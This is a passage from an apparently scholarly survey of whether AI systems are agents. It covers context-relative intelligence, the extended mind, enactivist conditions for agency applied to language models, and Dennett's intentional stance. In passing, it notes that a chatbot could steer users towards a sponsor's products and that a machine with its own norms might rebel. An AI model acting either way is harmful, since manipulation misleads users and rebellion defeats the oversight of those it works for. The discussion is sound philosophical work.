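Barack and Jaegle apply the test to three variations on Otto, all of whom have Alzheimer's disease. Their Otto has no notebook, but he eventually reaches a museum in Manhattan by making random turns, because the regular street grid limits how lost he can get. Notto has a notebook and gets there quickly. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and cannot find his car. Neither Otto nor Wotto has any aids, so the difference between them must come from the street grid. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the ability to navigate belongs to Otto-in-Manhattan. They generalise that agents usually cannot perform a task without parts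 of their context, so every agent alone fails the test.

The argument's weak point is how it separates the system from the stimulus. In the circuit, the bulb is not part of what has the disposition, and screwing it in is the stimulus. Barack and Jaegle first treat Manhattan the same way, writing that Otto passes the test because he would navigate if someone placed him there. Later they make the city part of the system. An individualist can keep the first treatment. Wotto would also find his way if someone moved him to Manhattan, so he has that disposition even in the woods, just as a swimmer in the desert can still swim.

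Barack and Jaegle answer that "A is intelligent" is short for "A-in-X is intelligent", where X is a context to which A is adapted. They have little objection to a rival description, on which the agent is what they call the agent-in-context. Saying of an agent called Wotto that "Wotto would navigate in Manhattan" then describes the same facts as saying "Wotto-in-Manhattan can navigate", and choosing between them makes little difference to predicting what anyone will do. This narrows the disagreement to a more substantial question, which is whether an agent has a level of intelligence that stays the same in every context.

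### Comparing systems across contexts

Barack and Jaegle deny that it does. They call intelligence "incommensurable", by which they mean that any measure of it is relative to an agent and a context. Suppose two coding assistants each attempt 100 repairs in each of two contexts. These scores are invented:

| | Search tool and tests available | Code pasted into the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 30 |
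| System B | 60 | 50 |

System A outscores System B with tools, and B outscores A without them. Both average 55 when the two conditions count equally, which hides this difference. If tools are available for 70 per cent of the work, A averages 65 and B 57. If they are available for 30 per cent, A averages 45 and B 53. The scores don't determine which percentage to use. Real systems do perform differently when the surrounding software changes, although how often their ranking also changes is an empirical question.

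Barack and Jaegle compare Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Mousterian period of the Stone Age, with George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George produces far better tools with far less effort. He would beat Fred on a modern aptitude test but do badly on a test of the skills that Fred's world demanded. Fred succeeded partly because he could submit to years of harsh apprenticeship and control his hands precisely. These traits might not help him if he were raised in George's world, so imagining both men raised there doesn't settle who is more intelligent.

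An individualist can accept that performance varies with context and still want an overall score. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one, which they called universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here π is the system's way of choosing actions and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the system can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could produce and in which total reward cannot exceed 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. Although the calculation includes environments, the resulting number describes only the system.

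The rejoinder is that this number depends on the weighting. Pretend that the two contexts in the table are the only environments, and write the scores as fractions. If the context with tools has a complexity of 3 bits and the context without them has 5, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32:

- System A: 0.8/8 + 0.3/32 ≈ 0.109
- System B: 0.6/8 + 0.5/32 ≈ 0.091

If the complexities are swapped, A scores about 0.063 and B about 0.081, so B comes first. This can happen because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the difference in length has an upper limit, since a fixed program can translate one into the other, but the limit can be large. A difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter's preference for simplicity is principled, but it doesn't determine which language to use, and someone who cares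 about hospitals or online shops may have good reason to weight environments differently.

In Barack and Jaegle's view, the measure defines one particular task, doing well on that weighted sum, and a system can be better or worse at it. They say the same of IQ tests and of the test suites that AI researchers use. Only experiments can then show whether a high score predicts success elsewhere.

Barack and Jaegle's word "incommensurable" suggests more than this argument supports. If System A had scored higher than System B in both columns, every weighting with positive weights would have put A first. The choice of weights affects the order only when each system scores higher than the other somewhere, so many comparisons may not need an agreed weighting. Barack and Jaegle accept that people can compare systems task by task, or overall once they have chosen a weighting, but they rule out a single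 ranking of all systems that needs no such choice.

Barack and Jaegle also have to say when a context has changed. If any difference creates a new agent-in-context, then Otto in the morning and Otto in the evening cannot be compared, and the word "intelligent" becomes useless. They reply by comparing the problem to fitting a line, *y* = *mx* + *b*. Changing *x* moves along the same line, whereas changing *m* or *b* gives a different line. Some features of a context are like *x* and others are like *m* and *b*, but they decline to say which. Their theory therefore does not settle whether a coding assistant with an updated harness is the same system in new circumstances or a new system.

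Barack and Jaegle also conclude from their thesis that artificial general intelligence is impossible in the strict sense, because no system is disposed to perform tasks in general. They argue that a machine that outperformed the smartest human at everything people now do would not refute them, since the technology needed to build it would also have changed the context in which people work. This reply protects the thesis, but it also means the thesis sets no limit on what developers could build. Someone who defines general intelligence as a high score on a long list of human tasks under stated conditions can accept everything Barack and Jaegle say.

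### Coupling and constitution

Adams and Aizawa object that interacting with a thinker does not make something part of the thinking. This is a problem for both the notebook argument and the argument from dispositions. They parody the inference they reject with a pencil that thinks two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician.

Clark replied in *Supersizing the Mind* (2008) that nobody credits the pencil with thoughts, and that a single patch of brain tissue would not think by itself either. He argued that something counts as part of a mind because of the role it plays in a larger system that does think, and that being coupled to that system is not enough. This is a fair account of the 1998 argument, which relied on what Otto's notebook does for him and on his constant, trusting use of it.

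Adams and Aizawa also deny that the notebook plays the right role. Ink marks have meaning only because people agree to use them in certain ways, but Adams and Aizawa hold that genuine thoughts do not get their meaning from such conventions. Human memory also has patterns that a notebook lacks, such as better recall of the beginning and end of a list than of the middle. Clark answers that he was comparing how information guides behaviour, not how it is stored. On his view, a Martian who stored memories as digital images would still remember things.

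The two sides describe memory at different levels of detail, and the choice of level depends partly on what one wants to explain. Clark's coarse description is enough to explain why Otto walked to 53rd Street, but a psychologist who studies forgetting needs the finer one. The point about meaning is harder to set aside for AI, because even the states inside a language model may owe whatever meaning they have to the people who wrote its training text.

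Barack and Jaegle call their form of the objection the problem of external grounds. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant. Perhaps the notebook and the street grid are likewise just things a person needs to navigate. They call this problem "profound" and admit that their test cannot solve it, because the test shows only what a disposition requires. So they add a "specificity condition", under which something is part of the system only if it is not present across all types of task. Otto needs oxygen for tennis and mathematics as well as for navigating, so oxygen is not part of the system. The street grid can be, because he needs it for navigating in particular.

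The agent is also present across all types of task, so this rule would exclude it from its own intelligence. Barack and Jaegle reply that the problem is which parts of an agent's context to include: "For better or worse, we presuppose the agent." They do not claim that their two conditions are necessary or sufficient in every case.

The specificity condition also conflicts with Clark and Chalmers's account, in which the notebook belongs to Otto's mind partly because he relies on it for all sorts of things. Under the condition, the more kinds of task the notebook serves, the weaker the case for counting it as part of the system. Similarly, the condition seems to exclude the coding assistant's harness, which is involved in every task, but could include a test suite used only for repairs, even though the harness is more permanent and more closely connected. Until someone resolves this conflict,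 the argument from dispositions shows that performance depends heavily on context, but not that this dependence is constitutive.

### Language models and outside memory

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a language model could be in Otto's position. They built a system called Digital Andy by connecting OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications. When a user types a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's input along with the question, without changing the model's weights.

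Smart and colleagues put 20 questions to the model under several conditions. Without the store, and instructed only to be a helpful assistant, it did not recognise Clark's term "wideware" and treated "Who is Otto?" as a question about a Germanic name. With the store it answered both correctly. But it also did so without the store when instructed to impersonate Clark, so its training data probably included his work. The store made a clearer difference with a question about Clark's cat, Lolo. The model answered it only when the app searched individual paragraphs, because searches of whole sections missed the relevant passage. Smart and colleagues judged the answers informally and recorded only one answer to each question per condition, so the results are more useful as examples of what is possible than as measurements of an effect.

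The overlap between the store and the training is not a serious obstacle to calling the system extended. If Inga could remember the museum's address but looked it up in a notebook anyway, the notebook would still guide her. The more important difference is that Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas Digital Andy's model plays no part in starting the search. The app calls the model, so one could just as well describe the model as part of the app's extended system. Smart, the lead author, concludes that Digital Andy is not a good example of an extended AI system and thinks systems in which the model triggers the search are better ones. His co-authors do not all give the same importance to whether the model starts the search.

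Today's coding assistant has features of both. It searches the shop's code when the model's output calls for a search, much as Otto opens his notebook. Its notes reach the model differently, because the harness loads the first part of the file at the start of every session. But the assistant wrote those notes itself, as Otto wrote his.

In Clark's recent work, a person is at the centre and the AI system plays the role of the notebook. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that humans by nature build hybrid thinking systems from biological and non-biological resources. He thinks recognising this should change how people see the threats and promises of AI.

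The conditions from 1998 fit a chatbot less well than they fit a notebook. A user has not already accepted what the chatbot will produce, and the same question can get different answers on different days, so it is hard to argue that the user believed the answer before asking. The claim about processing is easier to apply, since a person who develops an argument by exchanging drafts with a chatbot may be doing part of the thinking through it. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) introduce the word "midtended" for such work, which they place between creation that a person directs from within and processes that extend into outside resources.

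Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, goes further and treats language models as parts of extended human agency, not as autonomous subjects. He also reports criticism of the whole approach. The psychologist Jesper Aagaard objects that its supporters assume people and technology work in harmony, although devices can distract people and weaken their skills. Another critic, Haraldsen, points out that many digital systems serve their makers' commercial interests, which may conflict with the user's. Otto's notebook has no such interests behind it, but a chatbot could be easy to access and automatically trusted while steering its user towards a sponsor's products. Meeting these conditions therefore does not guarantee that a resource serves the person's own goals.

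### From a shared capacity to an agent

Even if the arguments for extended intelligence succeed, the larger system need not be an agent. The battery, wire and socket can together light a bulb, but the circuit is not an agent. Intelligence in Barack and Jaegle's sense does not require goals, so an agent-in-context need not have goals as a whole. They minimally define an agent as a policy that maps states and rewards to actions, plus whatever carries out the policy. In Otto-in-Manhattan, Otto fits that definition because he chooses the turns, even though the street grid helps explain why he arrives.

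Clark (2022), in *Extending the Predictive Mind*, suggests how such combinations form. The biological brain may select actions by predicting their consequences, and some of those actions bring outside resources into use. On this account, the thinking can spread across brain, body and world, while the brain still does the selecting.

Clark and Chalmers extend the agent as well as the mind. They reason that a person's beliefs are part of who that person is, so if some of Otto's beliefs are in his notebook, the notebook is part of Otto. This argument requires someone who already has beliefs and a self, not just improved performance. On Davidson's theory, the notebook entry could then be part of the belief that causes Otto to walk to 53rd Street, but Otto would still be the one walking. If a language model has no beliefs, its notes file cannot extend them, however much the notes improve its repairs.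 The navigation team is different because its members already have beliefs and goals. To count the team as a further agent, one would have to show that it has goals as a team and acts to achieve them, and its success in fixing the ship's position is not enough to show this.

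## The view that an agent must maintain itself and set its own norms

If a team, an animal or a machine has goals, something has to make those goals its own. Butlin thinks a history of learning does this. Enactivists think a living thing's goals are its own because of the way it maintains itself. Enactivism is the view that cognition arises in the activity of a self-maintaining being engaged with its world. Its name comes from 1991 work by Francisco Varela and colleagues.

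### The bacterium and the three conditions

The enactivists' usual example of a minimal agent is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Its metabolism uses the sugar to rebuild the cell, including the membrane, which keeps the metabolism going by holding its chemicals together. Because the cell maintains itself in this way, sugar is good for it and a poison that may break down the membrane is bad for it. The bacterium also affects which substances it meets. It has no map and detects only whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling, and it adjusts how often the filaments that propel it switch their direction of rotation. On average, this takes it to where there is more sugar.

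Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), compared definitions of "agent" from AI, robotics and philosophy. They found a common core, which is that a system does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, within an environment. From this they derive three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient for minimal agency:

- *Individuality*: the system's own activity sets it apart from its surroundings.
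- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the active source of its exchanges with the environment, at least some of the time.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates these exchanges according to intrinsic norms, meaning standards of success that arise from its own organisation.

They test the conditions on five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
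| Gas in a container | No: only the container holds it together | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes: it produces and maintains itself | No: the cell does not control the flow | Yes, if the result benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes: her body produces the movement | No: the movement follows no norm of hers | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No: the mother drives the exchange | Yes: warmth keeps the kitten alive | No |
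| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These judgments apply to particular exchanges, so the kitten can be an agent when it crawls towards its mother even though it is not one when it is being warmed.

Interactional asymmetry is hard to define exactly. One could say that the agent supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and steers with small movements. One could also look for changes in the agent that reliably come before changes in its surroundings. But someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, except for a fraction of a second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry by the system's influence on the conditions of the interaction:

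dS/dt = F<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)

dE/dt = G<sub>Q</sub>(S, E)

Δp = H<sub>T</sub>(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical because changes in S and in E each depend on both. In the third, the system alone changes one of the conditions, p, during a period T. The diver's muscles change her contact with the ground, and from then on gravity acts on her as it does on the person who fell. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable, which supports the view that agency depends on a chosen frame of description.

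In a later paper, *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) compares the energy of a whispered word with the energy needed to move people by force. The word carries about 10<sup>−9</sup> joules and can set millions of people moving to another country, whereas pushing their bodies there would take between 10<sup>9</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> joules. He takes the gap to show that agents move for reasons and generate the forces themselves. But a shout can release an avalanche, and a one-line request can start hours of work in a data centre. The gap shows that the energy was already available and needed only a trigger, so we cannot use it to identify agents without the normativity condition.

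### Dependence as part of agency

The full definition explains where the norms come from. An agent is a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other and makes at least one other possible. Each would run down on its own. The bacterium's metabolism and membrane are related in this way. The sugar in the water is not part of the network, because the metabolism depends on it but it doesn't depend on the metabolism. The network also needs certain external conditions, and its own organisation determines which ones. The network is an agent if it adjusts its exchanges with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its processes.

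On this definition, a system that needed nothing from outside could not be an agent. A stone lasts without doing anything, so it has nothing to fail at. A bacterium has to keep working to stay alive, a condition enactivists call precariousness.

An AI system's dependence on its surroundings therefore does not by itself rule out agency, because the kind of dependence matters. The bacterium needs sugar because of how it is organised, and swimming helps it get sugar. The coding assistant needs electricity, but repairing the login page does not help keep the power on, and a power cut leaves the stored weights unchanged.

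### The verdict on language models

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. They grant that some theories of mind would count these systems as agents. If thinking is drawing inferences from representations of the world, a model that goes from a forecast of rain to advice about umbrellas does it well. But they hold that an output is not automatically an action, just as a person pushed towards a bicycle by the wind has not reached for it.

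They conclude that the model does not meet the condition of *individuality*. People and machines outside the model build it and keep it running, and it works in an environment that others have set up. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the input as the model transforms it, the fixed set of operations that transforms it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. None of these produces the others in the way a cell's metabolism produces its membrane.

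Barandiaran and Almendros also say that a language model is not the product of its own activity, but some models are partly the product of their own or other models' output. In reinforcement learning, what a model writes affects how its weights change, and DeepSeek used a large model to generate about 800,000 chains of reasoning for training smaller ones. Developers still run the training and choose the rule for changing the weights. The training also ends before anyone uses the finished model, whereas a bacterium rebuilds itself for as long as it lives.

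In their view, language models do not meet the *normativity* condition either. A language model does not deteriorate if it performs badly, and its developers choose the measure of error that training reduces. As further evidence, they say a model can often find mistakes in its earlier output when asked, but does not recognise them otherwise.

Barandiaran and Almendros consider *interactional asymmetry* partly met. A bare model produces nothing until it receives a prompt, and then, in their image, it rolls down a fixed path to the next output. However, its outputs feed back into its input, and a harness extends this loop through plans, stored notes and tools. Barandiaran and Almendros say that such systems can partly escape being merely reactive by reshaping the landscape they roll through, but do not think a harness can supply the missing individuality and norms.

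### Purpose without an agent

Barandiaran and Almendros do not conclude that these systems are trivial. They distinguish an action, which an agent defines from within, from an operation, which someone else can describe as leading to an end. They use "task" as a neutral word for something a person does as an action and a machine does as an operation, such as repairing a login page.

They call the behaviour of language models "purpose-structured" because training on texts that express human purposes gives it the form of purposeful work. For example, the assistant may look for the cause of a fault before editing the code because programmers do so in its training text. They also call it "purpose-bounded" because later training keeps the outputs within limits that people can interpret and accept. On their account, neither feature gives the model a purpose of its own.

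This applies better to a model trained only on prediction than to today's coding assistants, which may have learned some of their habits from being rewarded for fixing code successfully. An enactivist can accept that point and reply that someone other than the model still decided what counted as success.

Barandiaran and Almendros call such a system an "interlocutor automaton". It is an automaton because it carries out complicated operations without human intervention but cannot define its own identity and norms. It is an interlocutor both as a partner in conversation and as a go-between that connects its users with a vast store of digitised text. They compare it to a library that talks. They propose that these systems have collective intelligence without agency, whereas Floridi describes them as agents without intelligence.

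The word "collective" refers to everything people have contributed. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens, which Barandiaran and Almendros equate with roughly 2 million books. They also include the shared work behind Wikipedia and open-source software, and the often badly paid labour of people who sort data and help make models safe. They say that human life is part of what constitutes a language model, not just its background or working environment.

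The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the text and the labour helped to produce the model but are not part of what runs. Even if the structure of the text survives in the weights, only that structure is part of the model, while the books and their authors are causes of it. Under the 2009 definition, sugar is outside the bacterium because it does not depend on the cell. Most of the writing used to train GPT-3 did not depend on GPT-3 either, so the definition also counts against the stronger claim.

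### Who evaluates, and by whose criteria

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, divide the issue of norms into two questions. One is whether a system evaluates its own behaviour. The other is whether the criteria for success come from the system itself. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, and the paper finds that reinforcement learning comes closer to enactive ideas than language models do. Their answers for different kinds of AI are roughly these:

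| Approach | Does the system evaluate its own behaviour? | Where do the criteria come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | No: outputs are right or wrong only by comparison with labels | The people who supply the labels |
| Language models | No: they imitate human text and need outside signals to judge their outputs | Outside the system |
| Symbolic planning | Only by checking whether a stated goal condition holds | Designers, in advance |
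| Feedback control | Yes, by how far it is from the target at each moment | Designers, through the target |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, by what a whole course of action led to | Designers, through the reward |

A thermostat uses feedback control, while DQN, which plays Atari games, uses reinforcement learning. A system that learns this way produces its own experience by acting, which resembles how a living thing engages with the world. But DQN did not set the norm that a high score is good.

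Some researchers have tried to make the criteria less external. In work on "intrinsic motivation", for instance, they reward a system for getting better at predicting or controlling its surroundings. Rafiee and Sutton consider this a step towards autonomy but not the full enactive kind, because the standard still does not come from what the system needs to maintain its own organisation.

Their description of language models as imitators leaves out the reinforcement learning that many now receive. A model trained to repair programs belongs partly in the last row of the table. It may still evaluate itself less than DQN does, because DQN keeps its estimates of value when it plays. Developers usually keep the tests or graders that supplied a language model's rewards, and the model keeps only the changes to its weights. Experiments would have to show whether those weights contain anything like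 an estimate of how well a task is going. The answer to the second question is clearer, since the developers chose the rewards.

Barandiaran and colleagues say researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function someone else has fixed. This rules out DQN, which Butlin counts as an agent. The bacterium does not learn to swim towards sugar, so Butlin's criterion seems to rule it out. Butlin bases agency on how a system came to behave as it does, whereas enactivists base it on what the system's organisation needs now.

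### Memory, long runs and mistakes

Barandiaran and Almendros base their verdict partly on the claim that a language model has no internal state. They suggest asking one to think of a number and keep it secret. The model cannot keep the number from one step to the next unless it writes the number down. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs.

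The claim is true of the bare model in the relevant sense, because the intermediate results that software often stores to avoid processing the same text twice could be recalculated from that text. The coding assistant as a whole also has a notes file that lets last week's work affect today's, so the claim is not true of it. Barandiaran and Almendros discuss such memory systems and compare some of them to a person's notebook.

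Even on enactivist grounds, internal state does not decide whether a system is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues discuss a controller that responds only to its present input. It cannot remember the order of past events, but if it can move around, it may still solve a task in which that order matters by exploiting the layout of the space. An assistant that edits a file and later rereads it also uses its surroundings to carry information forward. So a system without internal memory can do more than react to the latest input. But adding memory does not create intrinsic norms. If someone deletes the assistant's notes, the next repair may go worse for the programmer, but the assistant did not need the notes to stay in existence.

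The case for interactional asymmetry is stronger when an assistant works for a long time on one request. It may take many steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones, and the request explains less and less of what it does. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that errors build up when no person is checking. In their example, a system that is 98 per cent accurate at making a cake could still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step had an independent 98 per cent chance of being right, a 50-step job would be free of errors only about 36 per cent of the time. A system that works alone for long periods therefore needs to correct its own mistakes.

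Today's coding assistants evaluate their own work in one ordinary sense, since they revise their code after a failed test without waiting for the programmer. Rafiee and Sutton could reply that the test is an outside signal. But human programmers also run tests because they can't always see whether their code works, and nobody concludes from this that they can't evaluate their own code.

A stricter criterion would be whether a model corrects a mistake without a failed test or a hint from a user. The mechanism allows this, since a wrong sentence becomes part of the input and the next sentence can correct it. Training that rewards good chains of reasoning, which Barandiaran and Almendros describe, should encourage such corrections. Neither they nor Rafiee and Sutton measured how often current models make them, so their flat statements that models cannot do so are weak evidence about systems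 in 2026.

For enactivists, a system's corrections show that it has intrinsic norms only if its mistakes threaten something its own organisation requires. A thermostat corrects a room that is too cold, but the cold is not bad for the thermostat. Neither frequent corrections nor better performance would be enough to show that a system's mistakes threaten it in this way.

### Why self-maintenance should matter

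Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's identity cannot depend on an observer. A table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp form a "workplace" because someone finds it useful to group them. If an agent's identity also depended on an observer, that observer, who is an agent too, would need another observer, and so on without end. They follow the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artefact gets its identity from people while a living thing has its own.

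This argument shows that some beings must have an identity that no observer gives them, but not that every agent must. A robot's makers could decide where the robot ends and its surroundings begin, and it might still act within those limits. An enactivist would answer that the robot's agency, like its identity, would then come from its makers, but that requires a further argument.

Their other argument is that a system has norms of its own if it must act to maintain itself. If it would fall apart unless it did something, then it ought to do that thing, whatever anyone else wants from it. A cell can fail to get the food it needs, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the laws of nature. Jonas concluded that continuing to exist is the intrinsic goal of metabolism.

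A candle flame is a problem for this argument. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, so it helps to keep itself going and goes out if the process stops. Barandiaran and colleagues can deny that it is an agent, since it does not adjust its exchanges with its surroundings to protect itself. But it is odd to say that the flame ought to keep burning for its own sake. If needing something in order to continue does not create a norm for the flame, enactivists have to explain what the cell's more complex organisation adds. They can point to the cell's many processes that maintain one another, but Barandiaran and colleagues have not settled how a system can be sensitive to norms that arise from its whole organisation. They also leave open what to say about a reflex, which may protect an animal while working independently of the rest of its body.

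People also act against their own survival. A hunger striker acts for reasons while her body deteriorates. Enactivists reply that habits, social roles and a person's sense of who she is can maintain themselves too, as metabolism does. They last by being exercised, and they have their own norms. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a philosopher who is struggling to write a good paper about GPT and whose standards come from his identity as a philosopher. Similarly, the hunger striker may be maintaining a political commitment rather than her body.

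The reply is plausible, but it makes the condition easier to meet, because almost any lasting concern can count as part of an identity. Enactivists therefore need to distinguish patterns that maintain themselves from those that merely last.

### Machines without metabolism

If habits can ground agency, a machine does not have to be alive to be an agent, as Barandiaran and colleagues say directly. They consider being alive enough for agency when a creature has to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings, but think other self-maintaining networks might also qualify. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the three conditions do not mention life and argues that the enactive concept can cover systems composed of people and machines. If a company's staff maintain a model and the model earns the money for their wages, the company would have some of the mutual dependence that the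 model lacks by itself.

Rafiee and Sutton ask what an artificial agent would have to maintain, and suggest its battery, its hardware or its learned competence.

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger already keeps its battery charged, but its motor and casing last without its activity. It can sit in a cupboard for a year and start again after a charge. Surviving inactivity doesn't distinguish it from a bacterium, because laboratories freeze bacteria and revive them later. The difference, enactivists reply, is that a working bacterium constantly produces the parts that make it work, and the vacuum cleaner never does. Its designers also wrote the rule that sends it back to the charger, so it does not set that norm itself.

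A software agent could have more at stake if it paid for its own server by repairing other people's code, and the provider deleted it when the money ran out. Its work would then help to keep it in existence. But if its weights would last on a disk without the agent doing anything, the threat comes only from the provider's rule, and a backup copy would remove that threat. A machine whose parts or stored patterns decayed unless it renewed them would be closer to the bacterium.

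Learned competence may be the most promising route, because it resembles the maintenance of habits. A system could learn continually, lose skills it does not use, and look for chances to practise them. Each skill could help keep others going, as walking to work gives a person the chance to practise her job. Such a system might meet the individuality and normativity conditions through its behaviour, without a metabolism. Current language models do not meet them, because their weights stay fixed during use and their skills do not fade without practice.

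Barandiaran and Almendros leave open whether a genuine digital agent is possible. They also suggest that present systems' lack of self-made norms may be a safety feature. A machine with norms of its own could accept commands and adopt other people's standards, but it could also rebel.

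## The view that agency depends on who is describing or holding to account

Enactivists want an agent's boundary and norms to come from the agent itself and not depend on the observer. Some other writers say that a system is an agent only relative to a description, meaning a way of separating it from its surroundings and explaining what it does. Others say that agency is a social standing, which something has when people treat it as answerable for what it does. Both of these views deny that agency is a property of the system alone, but they can differ on particular cases. For example, describing a chess program as having goals may be the easiest way to predict its moves, but the program lacks the social standing of an agent because nobody holds it to account for a bad move.

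### Predicting by beliefs and desires

Dennett's test for goals, which Dung adopted, comes from a broader theory of how people explain behaviour. Dennett distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances. In the physical stance, people predict what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, they predict this from what the system is for, as when they expect an alarm clock to ring without knowing what is inside it. In the intentional stance, they treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly.

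All three kinds of prediction work on the coding assistant, at least in principle. A physicist with unlimited computing power could predict its next edit from the currents in the data centre's chips. An engineer who knows the harness can predict that it will send test results back to the model. The programmer expects the assistant to open the file that handles passwords, because it is trying to repair the login page and the error message mentions passwords. Only her prediction treats the assistant as an agent, and it takes the least work.

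Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than behaving in ways that the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail. Critics took this to mean that beliefs are useful fictions. Dennett replied that the stance picks out patterns that exist whether or not anyone notices them. In his 1981 essay "True Believers", he imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order shares by telephone and foresee every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But they miss that he could have placed the same order through countless other movements, with the same effect on the market.

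In his 1991 paper "Real Patterns", Dennett counts a pattern as real if someone can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. For example, a picture of alternating black and white squares with some stray dots contains a real pattern, because "alternating squares, except for these dots" is shorter than a list of every point. Dennett accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no fact about which was right. The describer therefore has some choice, but anyone who relies on a pattern that isn't there will make bad predictions.

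### Agents and devices

Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. In their terms, a device description is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the action that serves it best. An observer considers many descriptions of each kind and begins by giving "agent" and "device" equal probability. After watching the system, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

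P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the average probability, under the agent descriptions, of the behaviour that occurred. D is the same average under the device descriptions.

Suppose a robot passes four junctions, each with three exits, and goes left, right, left and straight on, which is the shortest way to its charger. The observer considers two possible goals, the charger and the front door, and expects a robot with a goal to take the best exit 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time. If the goal is the charger, the probability of this route is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.656. If the goal is the door, and every exit it took was wrong for reaching it, the probability is 0.05<sup>4</sup>, which is almost zero. G, the average of the two probabilities, is therefore about 0.328.

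The observer also considers three device rules: always go left, always go right and always go straight on. A robot with one of these rules follows it 90 per cent of the time and takes each of the other two exits 5 per cent of the time. "Always left" fits two of the four turns, so it gives the route a probability of 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 0.05<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.002. Each of the other two rules fits one turn and gives a probability of about 0.0001. D is then about 0.00075, and the probability that the robot is an agent is 0.328 / 0.32875, or about 99.8 per cent.

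Suppose a second observer knows that the charger gives off an infrared signal, and adds a fourth rule, that the robot takes the exit where the signal is strongest. This rule fits every turn, so D rises to about 0.165 and the probability of agency falls to about 67 per cent. The robot did the same thing in both cases, and the probability fell only because the second observer had one more explanation to consider.

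Orseau and colleagues ran their test on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their device rules based each move on the triangle's last move and what was directly in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, their figures favoured "device" by more than 250 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, they favoured "agent" by roughly 900 to one. The test also classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because the balloon was so hard to reach that simple reactions poorly explained even a clumsy route.

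In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device descriptions explained this path better when the agent descriptions allowed only one goal, but the agent descriptions did much better once Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change along the way. They therefore call the result a subjective probability, which reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases. It also reflects the lack of a third option, so a triangle that moved at random came out as a device with a probability of 92 per cent, although neither kind of description explained its path well.

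The difficulty remains even if the observer considers every device that a computer program could describe, giving more weight to shorter programs. Some of these programs consist of a general-purpose planner and a goal, so the observer can redescribe any agent as a device by including the planner's code. That code has a fixed length, which limits how far the evidence can favour "agent". Orseau and colleagues suggest that the observer should also give less weight to slow programs, since a planner needs a lot of computing time.

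The test looks only at behaviour. One of their examples is the network in the Go-playing system AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device would require listing a huge number of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well. The test therefore strongly favours describing the network as an agent, although a theory that requires agents to model the outcomes of their actions might exclude it. DQN and the imitator that copies its moves would also get the same result, while Butlin counts only DQN as an agent. Someone who shares his view will say that the test measures how useful it is to talk about goals. Dennett would answer that there is no further fact to measure.

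### Choosing a frame

Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer already knows where the system begins and ends. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that where to draw this boundary is one of several choices the observer must make. Drawing on Barandiaran and colleagues and on the philosopher Alvaro Moreno, they divide the enactive conditions for agency into four: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting one's behaviour to that goal. They argue that checking each condition first requires a choice that the system does not dictate, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

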